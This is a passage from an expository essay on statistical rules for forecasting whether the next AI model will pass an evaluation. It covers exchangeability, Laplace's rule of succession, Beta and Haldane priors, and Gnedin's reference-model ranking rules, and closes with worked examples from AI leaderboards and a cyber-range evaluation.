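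*Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) recounts that in 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned an exchangeable prior for schools because records showed that schools differed widely. Differences alone don't rule out exchangeability, since the ten coded models are exchangeable even though they differ widely too. But his objection holds when a forecaster can tell from the records which schools are likely to do better. Forecasters of AI results are usually in this position, since they know a model's developer and release date before they see its score. They can still judge models exchangeable within groups, such as the models of one developer, which is the idea behind partial exchangeability.

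Lindley calls exchangeability a personal judgement and accepts that two people may analyse the same results differently. He thinks only more experiments can settle such disputes. A forecaster with ten models may have to wait years for new releases to test, so she must learn what she can from the results she has.

### A chance of 1 in 120

In the record of ten models, the three passes came last. There are (10 × 9 × 8)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to place three passes among ten models. Under exchangeability, these are equally likely once we know that there were three passes, so the chance that the passes are the last three is 1/120, or about 0.8%. This figure is the same under Laplace's uniform prior as under any other prior.

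Yet Laplace's rule gives the eleventh model the same 33% chance for all 120 arrangements, and every other exchangeable rule ignores the order too. A forecaster can learn from the order only if she gave some probability in advance to a hypothesis in which order matters.

The 1/120 probability is not enough by itself to reject exchangeability, because every other arrangement is equally probable. If the second, sixth and eighth models had passed instead, that result would also have had a probability of 1/120, and nobody would have thought it strange. Lindley argues that it makes no sense to test a hypothesis without an alternative in mind. A result that is improbable under one hypothesis counts against it only if the result is considerably more probable under another.

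Steady improvement is an obvious alternative. Suppose each model's odds of passing are twice those of the model before it, and that the results are otherwise independent. If three of ten models pass, the chance that they are the last three is about 33%, whatever the first model's odds were. That is about 40 times the chance under exchangeability. A forecaster who thought the two accounts equally likely beforehand should now assign improvement a probability of about 98%. If she had assigned it only 10%, she should now assign it about 81%.

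This calculation is less trustworthy if the forecaster has already seen the results. If three passes at the start would have impressed her just as much, she should count two arrangements, which gives 1/60. If any three passes in a row would have caught her attention, she should count eight, which gives 1/15. She could also choose an alternative after seeing the data, such as "everything changed at the eighth model", that makes the observed order almost certain. But most forecasters would have named improvement over time as an alternative before seeing any results, so she should still take the 1/120 seriously here. She should give it less weight if she searched through 120 similar records, because she would expect one of them to look like this by chance.

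Even strong evidence against exchangeability does not show why it fails. The last three models may have been more capable, testers may have given them a better harness, or the answers may have leaked into their training data. These explanations can lead to different forecasts for the eleventh model.

An unremarkable order is weak evidence for exchangeability, especially when few models have passed. If one of ten models has passed, even the most suspicious order, in which the newest model is the one that passed, has a 1/10 chance under exchangeability. If none has passed, only one order is possible and the test provides no evidence, although a forecaster would most like to know whether the next model is different when an evaluation is hard and no model has yet passed it. The test also covers only models that already have results. Even if ten small models passed and failed in a thoroughly mixed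 order, the forecaster would still have to judge whether a much larger eleventh model belongs with them.

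## Updating rules with other priors

Laplace's rule starts every forecast at 50%. Davidson's variant allows another starting point, but that choice also fixes how quickly the record can move the forecast. A Beta prior separates the two choices. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and gives each pass rate p a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

When a = b = 1, the density is flat, as Laplace assumed. Raising a shifts weight towards high pass rates, and raising b shifts it towards low ones. Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, credits the proposal to the actuary G. F. Hardy in 1889 and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth in 1897, who both wanted a way to express prior knowledge.

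We can derive the forecast using I(x, y), the integral of pˣ⁻¹(1 − p)ʸ⁻¹ over p from 0 to 1. A record of A passes and B failures multiplies the prior density by pᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ, so x goes from a to A + a and y goes from b to B + b. One more pass would raise x by 1, so the chance that the next result is a pass is I(x + 1, y)/I(x, y), which we can evaluate using two facts.

1. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, I(x + 1, y) + I(x, y + 1) = I(x, y).
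2. Integration by parts gives I(x, y + 1) = (y/x) I(x + 1, y).

Together they make the ratio x/(x + y), so the next model passes with probability

(A + a)/(n + a + b)

Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* illustrates Laplace's rule with an urn that George Pólya proposed as a model of contagion. Each ball drawn goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with *a* white balls and *b* black ones, and white stands for a pass, then after *n* draws the chance that the next ball is white equals the Beta forecast.

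The sum a + b is the concentration, the number of imaginary earlier trials that the prior is worth. If s is the concentration and m = a/(a + b) is the starting estimate, the rule becomes a weighted average:

s/(n + s) × m + n/(n + s) × A/n

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and then sees three passes among ten models. Her forecast rises to 27% with a concentration of 2, to 20% with 10, and to 12% with 90. Davidson's formula is the case a = 1, where the concentration is always 1/f, so a starting estimate of 5% counts as 20 imaginary models and one of 1% counts as 100, regardless of how sure the forecaster is.

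### Three standard priors and a record of failures

Harold Jeffreys recommended a = b = 1/2 in 1946. This prior has a concentration of 1, and its density climbs steeply near 0 and 1. It assigns a 6.4% probability to pass rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. As a and b both approach zero, the limit is the Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), whose integral from 0 to 1 is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution. Its forecast is the observed share, A/n.

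| Prior | First model | After 0 of 10 | After 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Jeffreys (1/2, 1/2) | 50% | 4.5% | 31.8% |
| Haldane (0, 0) | undefined | 0% | 30% |
| Davidson with f = 5% (1, 19) | 5% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

The three standard priors give similar forecasts after three passes in ten, but very different ones after ten failures. With no passes, the forecast is a/(n + a + b), which is close to a/n when n is much larger than a + b. Doubling a then roughly doubles the forecast, however many models have failed.

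Each standard prior has a different flaw when the first models all fail. After ten failures, Laplace's prior gives a 50% chance that at least one of the next 11 models will pass, which is too high for an evaluation designed to be very hard. The Jeffreys prior gives a 50% chance of a pass among the next 31 models, but it still gives the first model a 50% chance. Haldane's prior rules out a pass after a single failure. Setting a = b = 0.01 approximates Haldane's prior and gives a forecast of 50% for the first model and, if that model fails, 1% for the second. These forecasts make sense only if the forecaster believes that either nearly all models pass the evaluation or nearly all fail it.

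### Getting the rule without a prior

The logician W. E. Johnson derived these rules without mentioning an unknown pass rate, in a proof published in 1932, after his death. Besides exchangeability, he assumed that the forecast for one type of outcome depends only on how often that type has occurred and on the total number of trials. I. J. Good later named the second assumption the sufficientness postulate.

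Suppose an evaluation can end in a pass, a near miss or a clear failure, and three of ten models have passed. Under Johnson's postulate, the eleventh model's chance of passing is the same whether the other seven all missed by one item or all scored zero.

Johnson only sketched his proof, and Zabell filled the gaps. The three forecasts must add up to 100%. Imagine that one of the clear failures had been a pass. The number of near misses has not changed, so the forecast for a near miss stays the same, and whatever the forecast for a pass gains, the forecast for a clear failure loses. The gain can depend only on the number of passes, and the loss only on the number of clear failures. These numbers can vary separately, because near misses make up the rest of the ten, so the gain and the loss can always match only if both are constant. Each forecast must therefore rise in a straight line with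 its own count. Exchangeability then settles how the line changes as n grows, which leads to

(count of that outcome + its weight)/(n + sum of the weights)

The proof also assumes that every finite sequence of results has positive probability and that the trials are not independent. If the sequence could continue forever, the weights must be positive.

With only two outcomes the proof fails. The number of failures is always n minus the number of passes, so the postulate adds nothing to exchangeability, and the forecaster must directly assume that the forecast rises in a straight line with the number of passes. This is a real restriction, because some exchangeable rules that use only the counts do not follow a straight line. One example is the rule for the urn that is either one-quarter or three-quarters white. After three draws with zero, one, two or three white balls, the chance that the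 next ball is white is 27%, 37.5%, 62.5% or 73%. The steps are 11, 25 and 11 points, while Laplace's rule would move by 20 points each time.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rediscovered much of this in the 1940s and 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he had read Johnson's earlier discussion of exchangeability, taken notes on it and forgotten it. In 1950 Carnap favoured the extension of Laplace's rule to several outcomes. Two years later he offered a "continuum of inductive methods", which for passes and failures is

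(A + λ/2)/(n + λ)

The weight λ is the prior's concentration, with the starting estimate fixed at 50%. Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule, and λ = 1 gives the Jeffreys forecast. The forecast approaches the observed share as λ approaches zero, and approaches 50% regardless of the results as λ grows without limit.

The postulates don't determine a value of λ, which is the main objection to the approach. After ten failures, λ = 0.2 gives the next model a 1% chance of passing and λ = 20 gives it 33%, though both values satisfy everything Johnson and Carnap required. If the forecaster also stops treating pass and fail symmetrically, as Carnap eventually allowed, the postulates don't determine the starting estimate either.

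De Finetti would not have seen this as a defect. He regarded such assumptions as a person's judgements about a situation, whereas Carnap at first regarded them as demands of reason, as Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*. On de Finetti's view, someone who uses a rule while denying its assumptions is inconsistent, but logic alone cannot oblige her to accept those assumptions. That seems right for evaluations, where the sufficientness postulate is hard to accept because it ignores near misses.

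Huttegger describes a partial remedy from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who averages over several Johnson–Carnap rules. On a wheel of fortune, a stop at one number can then raise the forecast for neighbouring numbers. A forecaster could treat bands of scores the same way, although the influence of neighbouring bands fades as more results come in.

### Haldane's mixture

Like the uniform prior, every Beta prior gives zero probability to a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. Carnap's system has the same feature, and he responded that confirming the next instance of a law was enough. Zabell's *Confirming universal generalizations* traces this zero probability directly to the sufficientness postulate and shows that a minimal change to the postulate removes it.

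Haldane had already dealt with the problem in 1932 by putting half the prior on the law that every trial succeeds and spreading the other half evenly over all pass rates. This mixture is quite different from the (0, 0) prior named after him. Wagenmakers and colleagues reconstruct the forecast after n passes in a row as follows.

1. If the law is true, n passes in a row are certain. If it is false, their probability is the average of pⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1).
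2. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the law now has probability 1/(1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).
3. If the law is true, the next trial succeeds for certain. If it is false, Laplace's rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). Weighting the two cases gives

(n + 1)/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) = (n + 1)(n + 3)/(n + 2)²

The chance of an exception is therefore 1/(n + 2)², the square of the chance under Laplace's rule.

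For failures, the law becomes "no model can pass". If a forecaster gives this law half the prior, the next model after n straight failures passes with probability 1/(n + 2)². After ten failures, that is 1/144, or about 0.7%, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule. The gap widens for longer forecasts. The probability of at least one pass among the next 11 models is 1/24, or about 4%, under the mixture and 50% under Laplace's rule. Under the mixture, this probability can never exceed 1/12, however many future models the forecast covers, because the law now has a probability of 11/12.

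Half is only a convention. If the law starts with probability w, the chance of a pass after n failures is

(1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1))

Haldane's printed version had 1 in place of 1 − w, an error that Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected. After ten failures, w = 10% gives a forecast of 3.75%, and w = 1% gives 7.5%. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider splitting the half equally between "always" and "never", which gives a forecast of 1/78, or 1.3%, after ten failures.

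### An evaluation that may be impossible

Suppose the pass mark is 40 of 43 items and the answer key is wrong on four of them. A model that answers every item correctly scores 39, so no model can pass. A time limit that is too short or a missing file could have the same effect.

But ten failures are much weaker evidence of such a fault than Haldane's mixture suggests. The mixture compares "impossible" with a uniform prior, under which ten failures in a row have a probability of only 1/11. If the evaluation is merely hard, ten failures are unsurprising. Their probability is 19/29, or 66%, under the Beta prior with a = 1 and b = 19, which gives the first model a 5% chance of passing. A forecaster who initially gave "impossible" a 10% chance should raise it to 55% if her alternative is the uniform prior, but only to 15% if her alternative is the hard-evaluation prior. With the hard-evaluation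 prior, she should give the next model a 2.9% chance of passing, slightly less than the 3.3% she would give if she ignored the possibility of a fault. This prior usually makes more sense than the uniform one, because few designers of a difficult test think a 90% pass rate is as likely as a 1% pass rate.

More failures cannot separate explanations that predict failure equally well. Karl Popper made this point about probability in general, and *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with swans. Observers who work only in Raleigh see only white swans, which fits "all swans are white" and "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are white" equally well. Similarly, "no model can ever pass" and "no model can pass until developers find a new training method" both make ten failures certain,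 so ten failures leave the odds between them unchanged. Yet the two explanations imply very different forecasts for models released years from now. Looking directly for faults in the evaluation would help more, for example by checking whether the scoring script accepts solutions that experts have verified.

A single genuine pass shows that passing is possible, so only the uniform part of the mixture remains. After ten failures and one pass, the mixture therefore gives the next model a 2/13, or 15%, chance of passing, the same as Laplace's rule. Before the pass, the mixture gave 0.7% and Laplace's rule gave 8%, so a forecaster who used the mixture receives a logarithmic penalty of 5.0 for the pass instead of 2.5.

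A pass may be the result of a scoring error. Suppose that no model can pass the evaluation honestly, but a scoring error gives each model a 1% chance of a false pass. The probability of ten failures followed by a pass is then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.01, or 0.9%, compared with 1/132, or 0.8%, under the uniform prior. If the forecaster initially considered the two explanations equally likely, then after the pass she should still give the faulty evaluation a 54% chance, and the next model about an 8% chance of passing. She should read the passing model's answers before she rules out a broken evaluation.

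### Estimating the prior from other evaluations

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the economist Francis Edgeworth and the statistician Karl Pearson defended the uniform prior by arguing that experience often roughly supports it. Zabell notes that experience could then support other priors equally well. Statisticians now often estimate a prior from similar cases, an approach called empirical Bayes.

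Suppose, for example, that a forecaster finds 20 earlier evaluations of similar difficulty, each with results for ten models.

| Models that passed, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluations | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On average, two models in ten passed, so the starting estimate m is 20%. The concentration comes from how much the evaluations differ. The variance of the counts is 4. If every evaluation had a pass rate of exactly 20%, chance alone would produce a variance of only 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With a Beta prior of concentration s, the expected variance for n models is

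n × m(1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1)/(s + 1))

Setting 1.6 × (1 + 9/(s + 1)) equal to 4 gives s = 5, so a = 1 and b = 4. On a new evaluation from the same group, the first model has a 20% chance of passing. After ten failures, the next model has a 1/15 (6.7%) chance, and after three passes in ten, it has a 4/15 (27%) chance.

The same formula shows when an extreme concentration would be right. If the variance had been only 1.6, the evaluations would show no sign of real differences, and the forecaster should stay at 20% whatever the new record showed. If all ten models had passed four of the evaluations and failed the other 16, the variance would be 16 and the concentration zero. One result on an evaluation would then be enough to predict the rest, as under Haldane's (0, 0) prior.

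The forecaster can also check whether she needs a separate weight for impossible evaluations. Under her estimated prior, an evaluation has a 4/14 chance of no passes among ten models, so she should expect 5.7 such evaluations out of 20. She observed six, so these data give her no reason to add Haldane's law, though she could not detect one broken evaluation among the six this way.

Twenty evaluations give only a rough estimate of the concentration. Leaving out the one that seven models passed raises the estimate from 5 to 8.3, though the forecast after ten failures rises much less, from 6.7% to 7.9%. The choice of evaluations is a bigger concern, because the method treats the new evaluation as exchangeable with the earlier 20. If designers tend to withdraw evaluations that no model passes, the remaining ones will make the starting estimate too high. Forecasters can also compare concentrations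 by how well each predicts real AI results.

### A proposal to do without a prior

Martin and colleagues find all the usual point estimates unsatisfactory. They reject the observed share because, after ten passes out of ten, it predicts another pass with certainty. They doubt Laplace's estimate and the Jeffreys estimate because both supposedly start from ignorance but give different answers for the same data.

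Their alternative gives each pass rate a possibility between 0 and 1. They measure how well a rate fits a record by dividing the record's probability under that rate by its probability under the best-fitting rate. A rate's possibility is a kind of p-value, the chance, if that rate were true, of getting a record that fits it no better than the actual one does. After ten passes in ten trials, a pass rate of 90% has a possibility of 0.42, and rates below 73.3% have possibilities under 0.05. If a forecaster always keeps the rates whose possibilities are above 0.05, her set will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

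The single estimate is the number with the smallest worst-case expected squared error across all probability distributions compatible with these possibilities. For ten passes in ten trials, it is about 94%. By symmetry, ten failures give about 6%, which lies between the Jeffreys forecast of 4.5% and Laplace's 8.3%.

The objection to priors meant to express ignorance is fair, since Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior cannot both be the one neutral choice. But it doesn't apply to a forecaster who chose her prior to express what she knows, or who estimated it from other evaluations. Both Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior pull estimates towards 1/2, though the Jeffreys prior has half the concentration. For three passes in ten, the Jeffreys forecast is 31.8%, which is closer to 1/2 than the observed 30% is. One argument made for the objection, that the Jeffreys prior pulls estimates towards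 0 or 1, is therefore wrong.

The new estimate is also hard to prefer for its forecast, because a symmetric Beta prior with a concentration of about 1.4 would give the same 6% after ten failures. The method still involves arbitrary choices, since squared error is one of many possible losses and the paper accepts that other measures of fit could replace the one it uses. The 95% guarantee applies to the set of pass rates and does not show that the 6% forecast would earn better Brier scores than 4.5% or 8.3%.

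Martin and colleagues concede that assuming no prior knowledge is unrealistic. A forecaster with results from 20 similar evaluations would have to ignore them. The authors' set of plausible rates is still useful for showing how little ten results can establish. After ten failures, it runs from 0 to about 27%, so those results alone are not enough to choose between a forecast of 0.7% and one of 8%.

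## Updating rules for tests against an earlier model of unknown rank

In some evaluations, a new model passes if it beats one particular earlier model, called the reference model. Testers often use this method when another AI model judges which of two answers is better, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly as models are added. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that a bad reference can lower the correlation between the resulting rankings and human rankings by up to 0.30, and that the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

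A forecaster may know how the testers chose the reference model but not how strong it is. In August 2026 Gnedin published a mathematical model for making a forecast from this kind of knowledge. He writes about players in general, so his results apply to AI models only if those models meet his assumptions.

### Counting slots in a ranking

There are k past models, ranked from 1 (the strongest) to k, with no ties. The forecaster can't see the ranking and considers every order equally likely. She knows the procedure used to pick the reference model, such as "take the best". R0 is the reference model's rank among the past models.

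A new model from the same population is equally likely to land in any of the k + 1 slots in the ranking, including those above the top model and below the bottom one. R0 of these slots are above the reference, so the new model passes with probability R0/(k + 1). For example, if the reference ranks second among five past models, two of the six slots are above it and the probability is 1/3.

A pass pushes the reference down one place, and a failure leaves its rank unchanged. After A passes and B failures among n newcomers, the reference has rank R0 + A, which Gnedin calls the running rank. The ranking now holds n + k models and has n + k + 1 slots, of which R0 + A are above the reference. Since the forecaster doesn't know R0, she uses its expected value given the record, and the next model passes with probability

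(expected R0 + A)/(n + k + 1)

The record carries information about R0 because a high-ranking reference is hard to beat. If the reference started at rank r, the first pass had r slots open to it, the second had r + 1, and so on. The first failure had k + 1 − r slots, the second k + 2 − r, and so on. The total number of slots at each step is the same for every r, so it cancels. The probability that the reference started at rank r is therefore proportional to

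p(r) × r(r + 1)…(r + A − 1) × (k + 1 − r)(k + 2 − r)…(k + B − r)

Here p(r) is the probability that the procedure picks rank r. The first product is 1 if there are no passes, and the second is 1 if there are no failures.

Reordering the results only reorders these factors, so the results are exchangeable. The number of newcomers is also unlimited, so de Finetti's theorem applies. The unknown pass rate is the share of the population that would beat the reference, and how the reference was chosen determines the prior over that share.

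### A reference chosen without regard to strength

With only one past model, R0 must be 1, and the forecast is (A + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. The reference model has the same role as the marker ball on Bayes's table.

Laplace's rule also holds if the testers pick the reference at random from any number of past models. The reference is then a random member of the population, and the other past models don't matter because no newcomer is tested against them. For example, with four past models, three passes and seven failures, the formula gives ranks 1 to 4 probabilities of 33%, 40%, 22% and 5%. The expected R0 is 2, down from 2.5 before the tests, so the forecast is (2 + 3)/15 = 1/3, as under Laplace's rule. The result is the same if the testers always take one particular rank but the forecaster has no idea which.

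Gnedin also considers a test in which a newcomer must beat the reference on each of several independent measures. With two measures and a randomly chosen reference, the first newcomer passes with probability 1/4. After ten failures, the next newcomer has a 5.8% chance of passing, compared with 8.3% under Laplace's rule. After ten passes, the chance is 84%, compared with 92%. Real measures, such as accuracy on two kinds of programming task, tend to rise together, which would bring the forecasts closer to Laplace's.

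### The best of several past models

Testers often want a strong reference. If they take the best of k past models, R0 is 1 for certain and the rule becomes

(A + 1)/(n + k + 1)

If the reference is the best of k past models, the first newcomer passes with probability 1/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the best. If the first n newcomers have all failed, at least one of the next m will pass exactly when the best of all n + k + m models is among those m, so the chance is m/(n + k + m). For example, with ten past models and no newcomers tested yet, the chance that at least one of the next ten passes is 50%.

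This is Davidson's rule with f = 1/(k + 1). His starting probability of 5% corresponds to a reference that is the best of 19 past models. When the evaluation is a contest with an earlier leader, a forecaster can choose f by counting the models that the leader has already beaten and adding one for the leader itself to get k.

More generally, if the reference is the rth best of k past models, the rule is (A + r)/(n + k + 1). This matches a Beta prior with a = r and b = k + 1 − r, so the concentration is k + 1. If the reference is the second best of 19, for example, the first new model has a 10% chance of beating it, and the concentration is 20.

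### A four-player tournament

The initial rank can remain uncertain even when the forecaster knows exactly how the reference was chosen. In one of Gnedin's examples, four past players meet in two random pairs, and the weaker of the two winners becomes the reference.

The strongest player always wins its pair. With probability 2/3, the second strongest is in the other pair and wins it, so the reference has rank 2. With probability 1/3, the two strongest are paired together, so the third strongest wins the other pair and becomes the reference.

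The forecast follows in three steps.

1. After A passes and B failures, the posterior formula gives ranks 2 and 3 weights in the ratio 2(B + 2) to A + 2. The probability of rank 3 is therefore (A + 2)/(A + 2B + 6).
2. The expected R0 is 2 plus that probability.
3. Adding A and dividing by the A + B + 5 slots gives

(A + 2)(A + 2B + 7)/((A + B + 5)(A + 2B + 6))

The first newcomer passes with probability 7/15, or about 47%. If three of the first ten newcomers pass, the probability of rank 3 drops from 33% to 5/23, or about 22%. The expected number of passing slots is then 2.22 + 3 = 5.22 out of 15, so the eleventh newcomer passes with probability of about 35%.

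### The rules side by side

The table adds the Jeffreys rule and Haldane's mixture, which puts half the prior on "none can pass". Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss the mixture in its original form, for an unbroken run of successes.

| Rule | First model | After 3 of 10 | After 0 of 10 | After 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
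| Tournament | 46.7% | 34.8% | 13.8% | 85.0% |
| Best of four | 20% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |
| Haldane's mixture | 25% | 33.3% | 0.7% | 91.7% |

The Jeffreys rule stays closer to the observed share than Laplace's does because its concentration is half as large. Testing against a member of a finite group of earlier models cannot produce the Jeffreys rule, because Gnedin's priors are all polynomials in the pass rate, while the Jeffreys density becomes infinite at 0 and 1.

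The tournament rule starts with almost the same prediction as Laplace's rule, but its predictions are much less extreme after a one-sided record. This is because the tournament has already shown that the reference is neither the best nor the worst of its group: it beat its partner but is weaker than the winner of the other pair. After ten failures, at least two of the 15 slots are still above the reference, whereas Laplace's rule leaves one slot out of 12. After ten passes, at least two slots are still below it, and there is a 25% chance of a third.

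A best-of-four reference has no past model above it, so after ten failures the forecast chance of a pass is lower than Laplace's. The difference from Laplace's rule is larger after ten passes. Although all ten newcomers have beaten a model that had beaten three others, the rule still gives the next newcomer a 27% chance of failing, because four of the 15 slots are below the reference. That forecast makes sense only if the past models were as strong as the newcomers. If they were much weaker, ten passes in a row would be unsurprising.

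Haldane's mixture differs from Laplace's rule only while no model has passed. If ties count as failures, it suits a reference model that scored 43 out of 43, since no model can beat that score. For an ordinary reference model from a finite group, Gnedin's model always leaves at least one position above it where a new model could rank.

These differences shrink once both counts are large. R0 can't be below 1 or above k, so any rule for four past models gives a forecast between (A + 1)/(n + 5) and (A + 4)/(n + 5). These limits are 20 percentage points apart after ten results and 0.3 points apart after 1,000. The imaginary results in Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys rule also have less effect as real results accumulate. After 300 passes among 1,000 models, all five rules in the table give forecasts between 29.9% and 30.1%.

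If no model passes, the relative gaps between the forecasts persist however long the record is, as they do among the standard priors. After 1,000 straight failures, the tournament rule's forecast is still about four times the Jeffreys forecast.

### Newcomers from a stronger population

The slots are equally likely only if newcomers and past models come from the same population. Gnedin (2026), in *The Dual-Population Benchmark Model*, shows what happens otherwise. He gives each group of players a weight, such that a player of weight 2 beats one of weight 1 in two cases out of three. If the reference is the best of the past players, and s is their total weight measured in units of one newcomer's weight, the rule becomes

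(A + 1)/(n + 1 + s)

With equal weights, s is k and we get the best-of-k rule. If the reference is the best of ten past models but each newcomer has twice the weight of a past model, s is 5, and the first newcomer's chance of passing is 1/6 (17%) instead of the 1/11 (9%) that equal weights would give. After three passes in ten, the forecasts are 25% with the correct weights and 19% with equal weights, so the record corrects part of the error from assuming equal weights. Laplace's rule also needs the populations to match. If the single past model has half the weight of a newcomer, the first newcomer passes with probability 2/3, instead of the 1/2 that Laplace's rule gives.

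This assumption is the hardest to accept for AI, because developers build new models to be better than old ones. The formula with s allows for a single jump between the past group and the newcomers, but not for steady improvement among the newcomers, because their results would then no longer be exchangeable.

### Working backwards to the procedure

Gnedin shows that a finite record of results is not enough to identify the procedure the testers used to choose the reference, and that some different procedures give identical forecasts for every possible record.

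Suppose the reference is the third best of four past models. If we add three more past models that newcomers won't be tested against, the reference will rank 3, 4, 5 or 6 among the seven, with probabilities 4/35, 9/35, 12/35 and 10/35. Another group of testers could start with seven models and pick the reference at random, choosing each of those ranks with the same probability. Both procedures give the first newcomer a 60% chance of beating the reference, and no later results can show which procedure was used.

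Other procedures do make different forecasts but are still hard to tell apart. Suppose one team uses the middle of three past models, and another tosses a coin once to choose between the best and the worst. Both procedures give the first newcomer a 50% chance. After ten failures, the forecasts are 14.3% for the middle model and 7.4% for the coin toss, because the coin probably picked the best model. Yet ten failures are only about three times as probable under the coin toss as under the middle model, so even this one-sided record is only modest evidence for the coin toss.

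Even an endless record of results against this reference might not show which of the two procedures the testers used to choose it. The record would give the share of newcomers that beat the reference, but the testers chose the reference only once. If that share were 20%, the odds between the two procedures would barely move, to about 1.06 to 1 in favour of the coin toss. The forecaster would need results from many evaluations whose testers chose references in the same way, much as she needs many evaluations to estimate a Beta prior, so it is easier to ask the testers which procedure they used.

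### References chosen later, or replaced

The procedure must choose the reference model from the past models alone. If the reference is the middle of three past models, a pass by the first newcomer raises the next newcomer's chance of passing from 1/2 to 3/5. If the three models include the two being tested, as in Gnedin's three-player example, the slot argument no longer applies, and a pass by the first lowers the second's chance to zero. The same problem arises when testers look at all the scores and then pick a reference from the middle of the ranking.

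The rules also assume that the reference stays the same. On many leaderboards, however, a newcomer passes by beating the current leader and then becomes the next reference. Starting from one past model, the jth newcomer must be the best of j + 1 models to pass, so it passes with probability 1/(j + 1), regardless of earlier results. The eleventh newcomer has a 1/12 chance whether none, three or all of the first ten passed. Applying Laplace's rule to three passes in ten would give 33%, which is four times too high under these assumptions.

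### When wins don't form a ranking

Gnedin's players have a strict order, so a player that beats the reference also beats everyone the reference beats. AI models judged by another model don't always follow such an order. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If each model had a consistent strength, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Such violations were mild at the level of whole models, but they grew as the models got closer in performance, and rankings depended heavily on which model served as the reference.

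Chance causes a similar problem, since a slightly stronger newcomer can lose on a short evaluation. Suppose luck or an inconsistent judge reverses one result in ten. Even a reference model stronger than every newcomer would then lose 10% of its contests. The forecast that a newcomer will win should therefore never fall below 10%, however many have failed, but the best-of-four rule gives 6.7% after ten failures.

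## When models differ in training

The slot rules, like all rules that use only counts, fail when new models come from a stronger population than the past models. Capability usually rises from one release to the next, and sometimes a new training method, or training on material close to the evaluation, produces models that hardly resemble the earlier ones. Models with the same developer, data or ancestor also tend to pass and fail together, so ten results from related models can carry much less information than ten independent results.

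### Counting new highs

A simple way to test whether scores are exchangeable over time is to count how often a model beats every model before it. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the highest of the first k scores is equally likely to belong to any of the k models. The kth model therefore sets a new high with probability 1/k, and the expected number of new highs among n models, counting the first, is

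1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum grows slowly, from about 2.9 for ten models to 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. It does not depend on how the scores are distributed.

Epoch AI computes its Capabilities Index, a single measure of ability, from results on more than 50 evaluations. GPT-4 led the index from its release in March 2023, and 17 more models had taken the lead by June 2026, typically for about seven weeks each. Counting GPT-4, that makes 18 new highs among the 168 models in the index. If the models' scores were exchangeable, we would expect 5.7 new highs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the chance of 18 or more would be below 1 in 100,000. We would need about 37 million exchangeable models to expect 18.

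Epoch AI cautions that some leads ended on differences smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. This makes it less clear which model was really ahead, but it doesn't reconcile the results with exchangeability. Adding random error to exchangeable scores leaves them exchangeable, so the expected count is still 5.7.

Only about one in ten models released after GPT-4 was the best so far when it came out, because developers also release small and cheap models. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the next model is a flagship as well as when it will appear.

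Scores on a single evaluation can rise quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the news outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for the corrected set of 43. But the gap is more than 90 points, while the standard error from chance on 43 items is at most 7.6 points. An average over all the models tested in those 14 months would poorly predict the next model's score.

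### Eight failures on a network range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. None of the eight earlier models in AISI's comparison, four from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, had finished.

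If passing means finishing at least once, all eight models before Mythos Preview failed. Laplace's rule gives the ninth model a 1/10 chance of passing, the Jeffreys prior gives 5.6%, and Haldane's mixture gives 1%. Two of the eight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were limited to 10 million tokens per attempt instead of 100 million. Leaving them out raises Laplace's forecast to 1/8.

We could also treat each attempt as a trial. The other six models made 40 attempts with the full budget and never finished. Laplace's rule then gives a 10/51 chance, or about 20%, that at least one of ten new attempts succeeds. The chance of three or more successes is

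(10/51) × (9/50) × (8/49) = 0.6%

The 20% forecast looks reasonable, but the same calculation makes the actual result very surprising. The calculation treats an attempt by Mythos Preview as exchangeable with one by any earlier model. If a new model is much more capable, each of its ten attempts is more likely to succeed.

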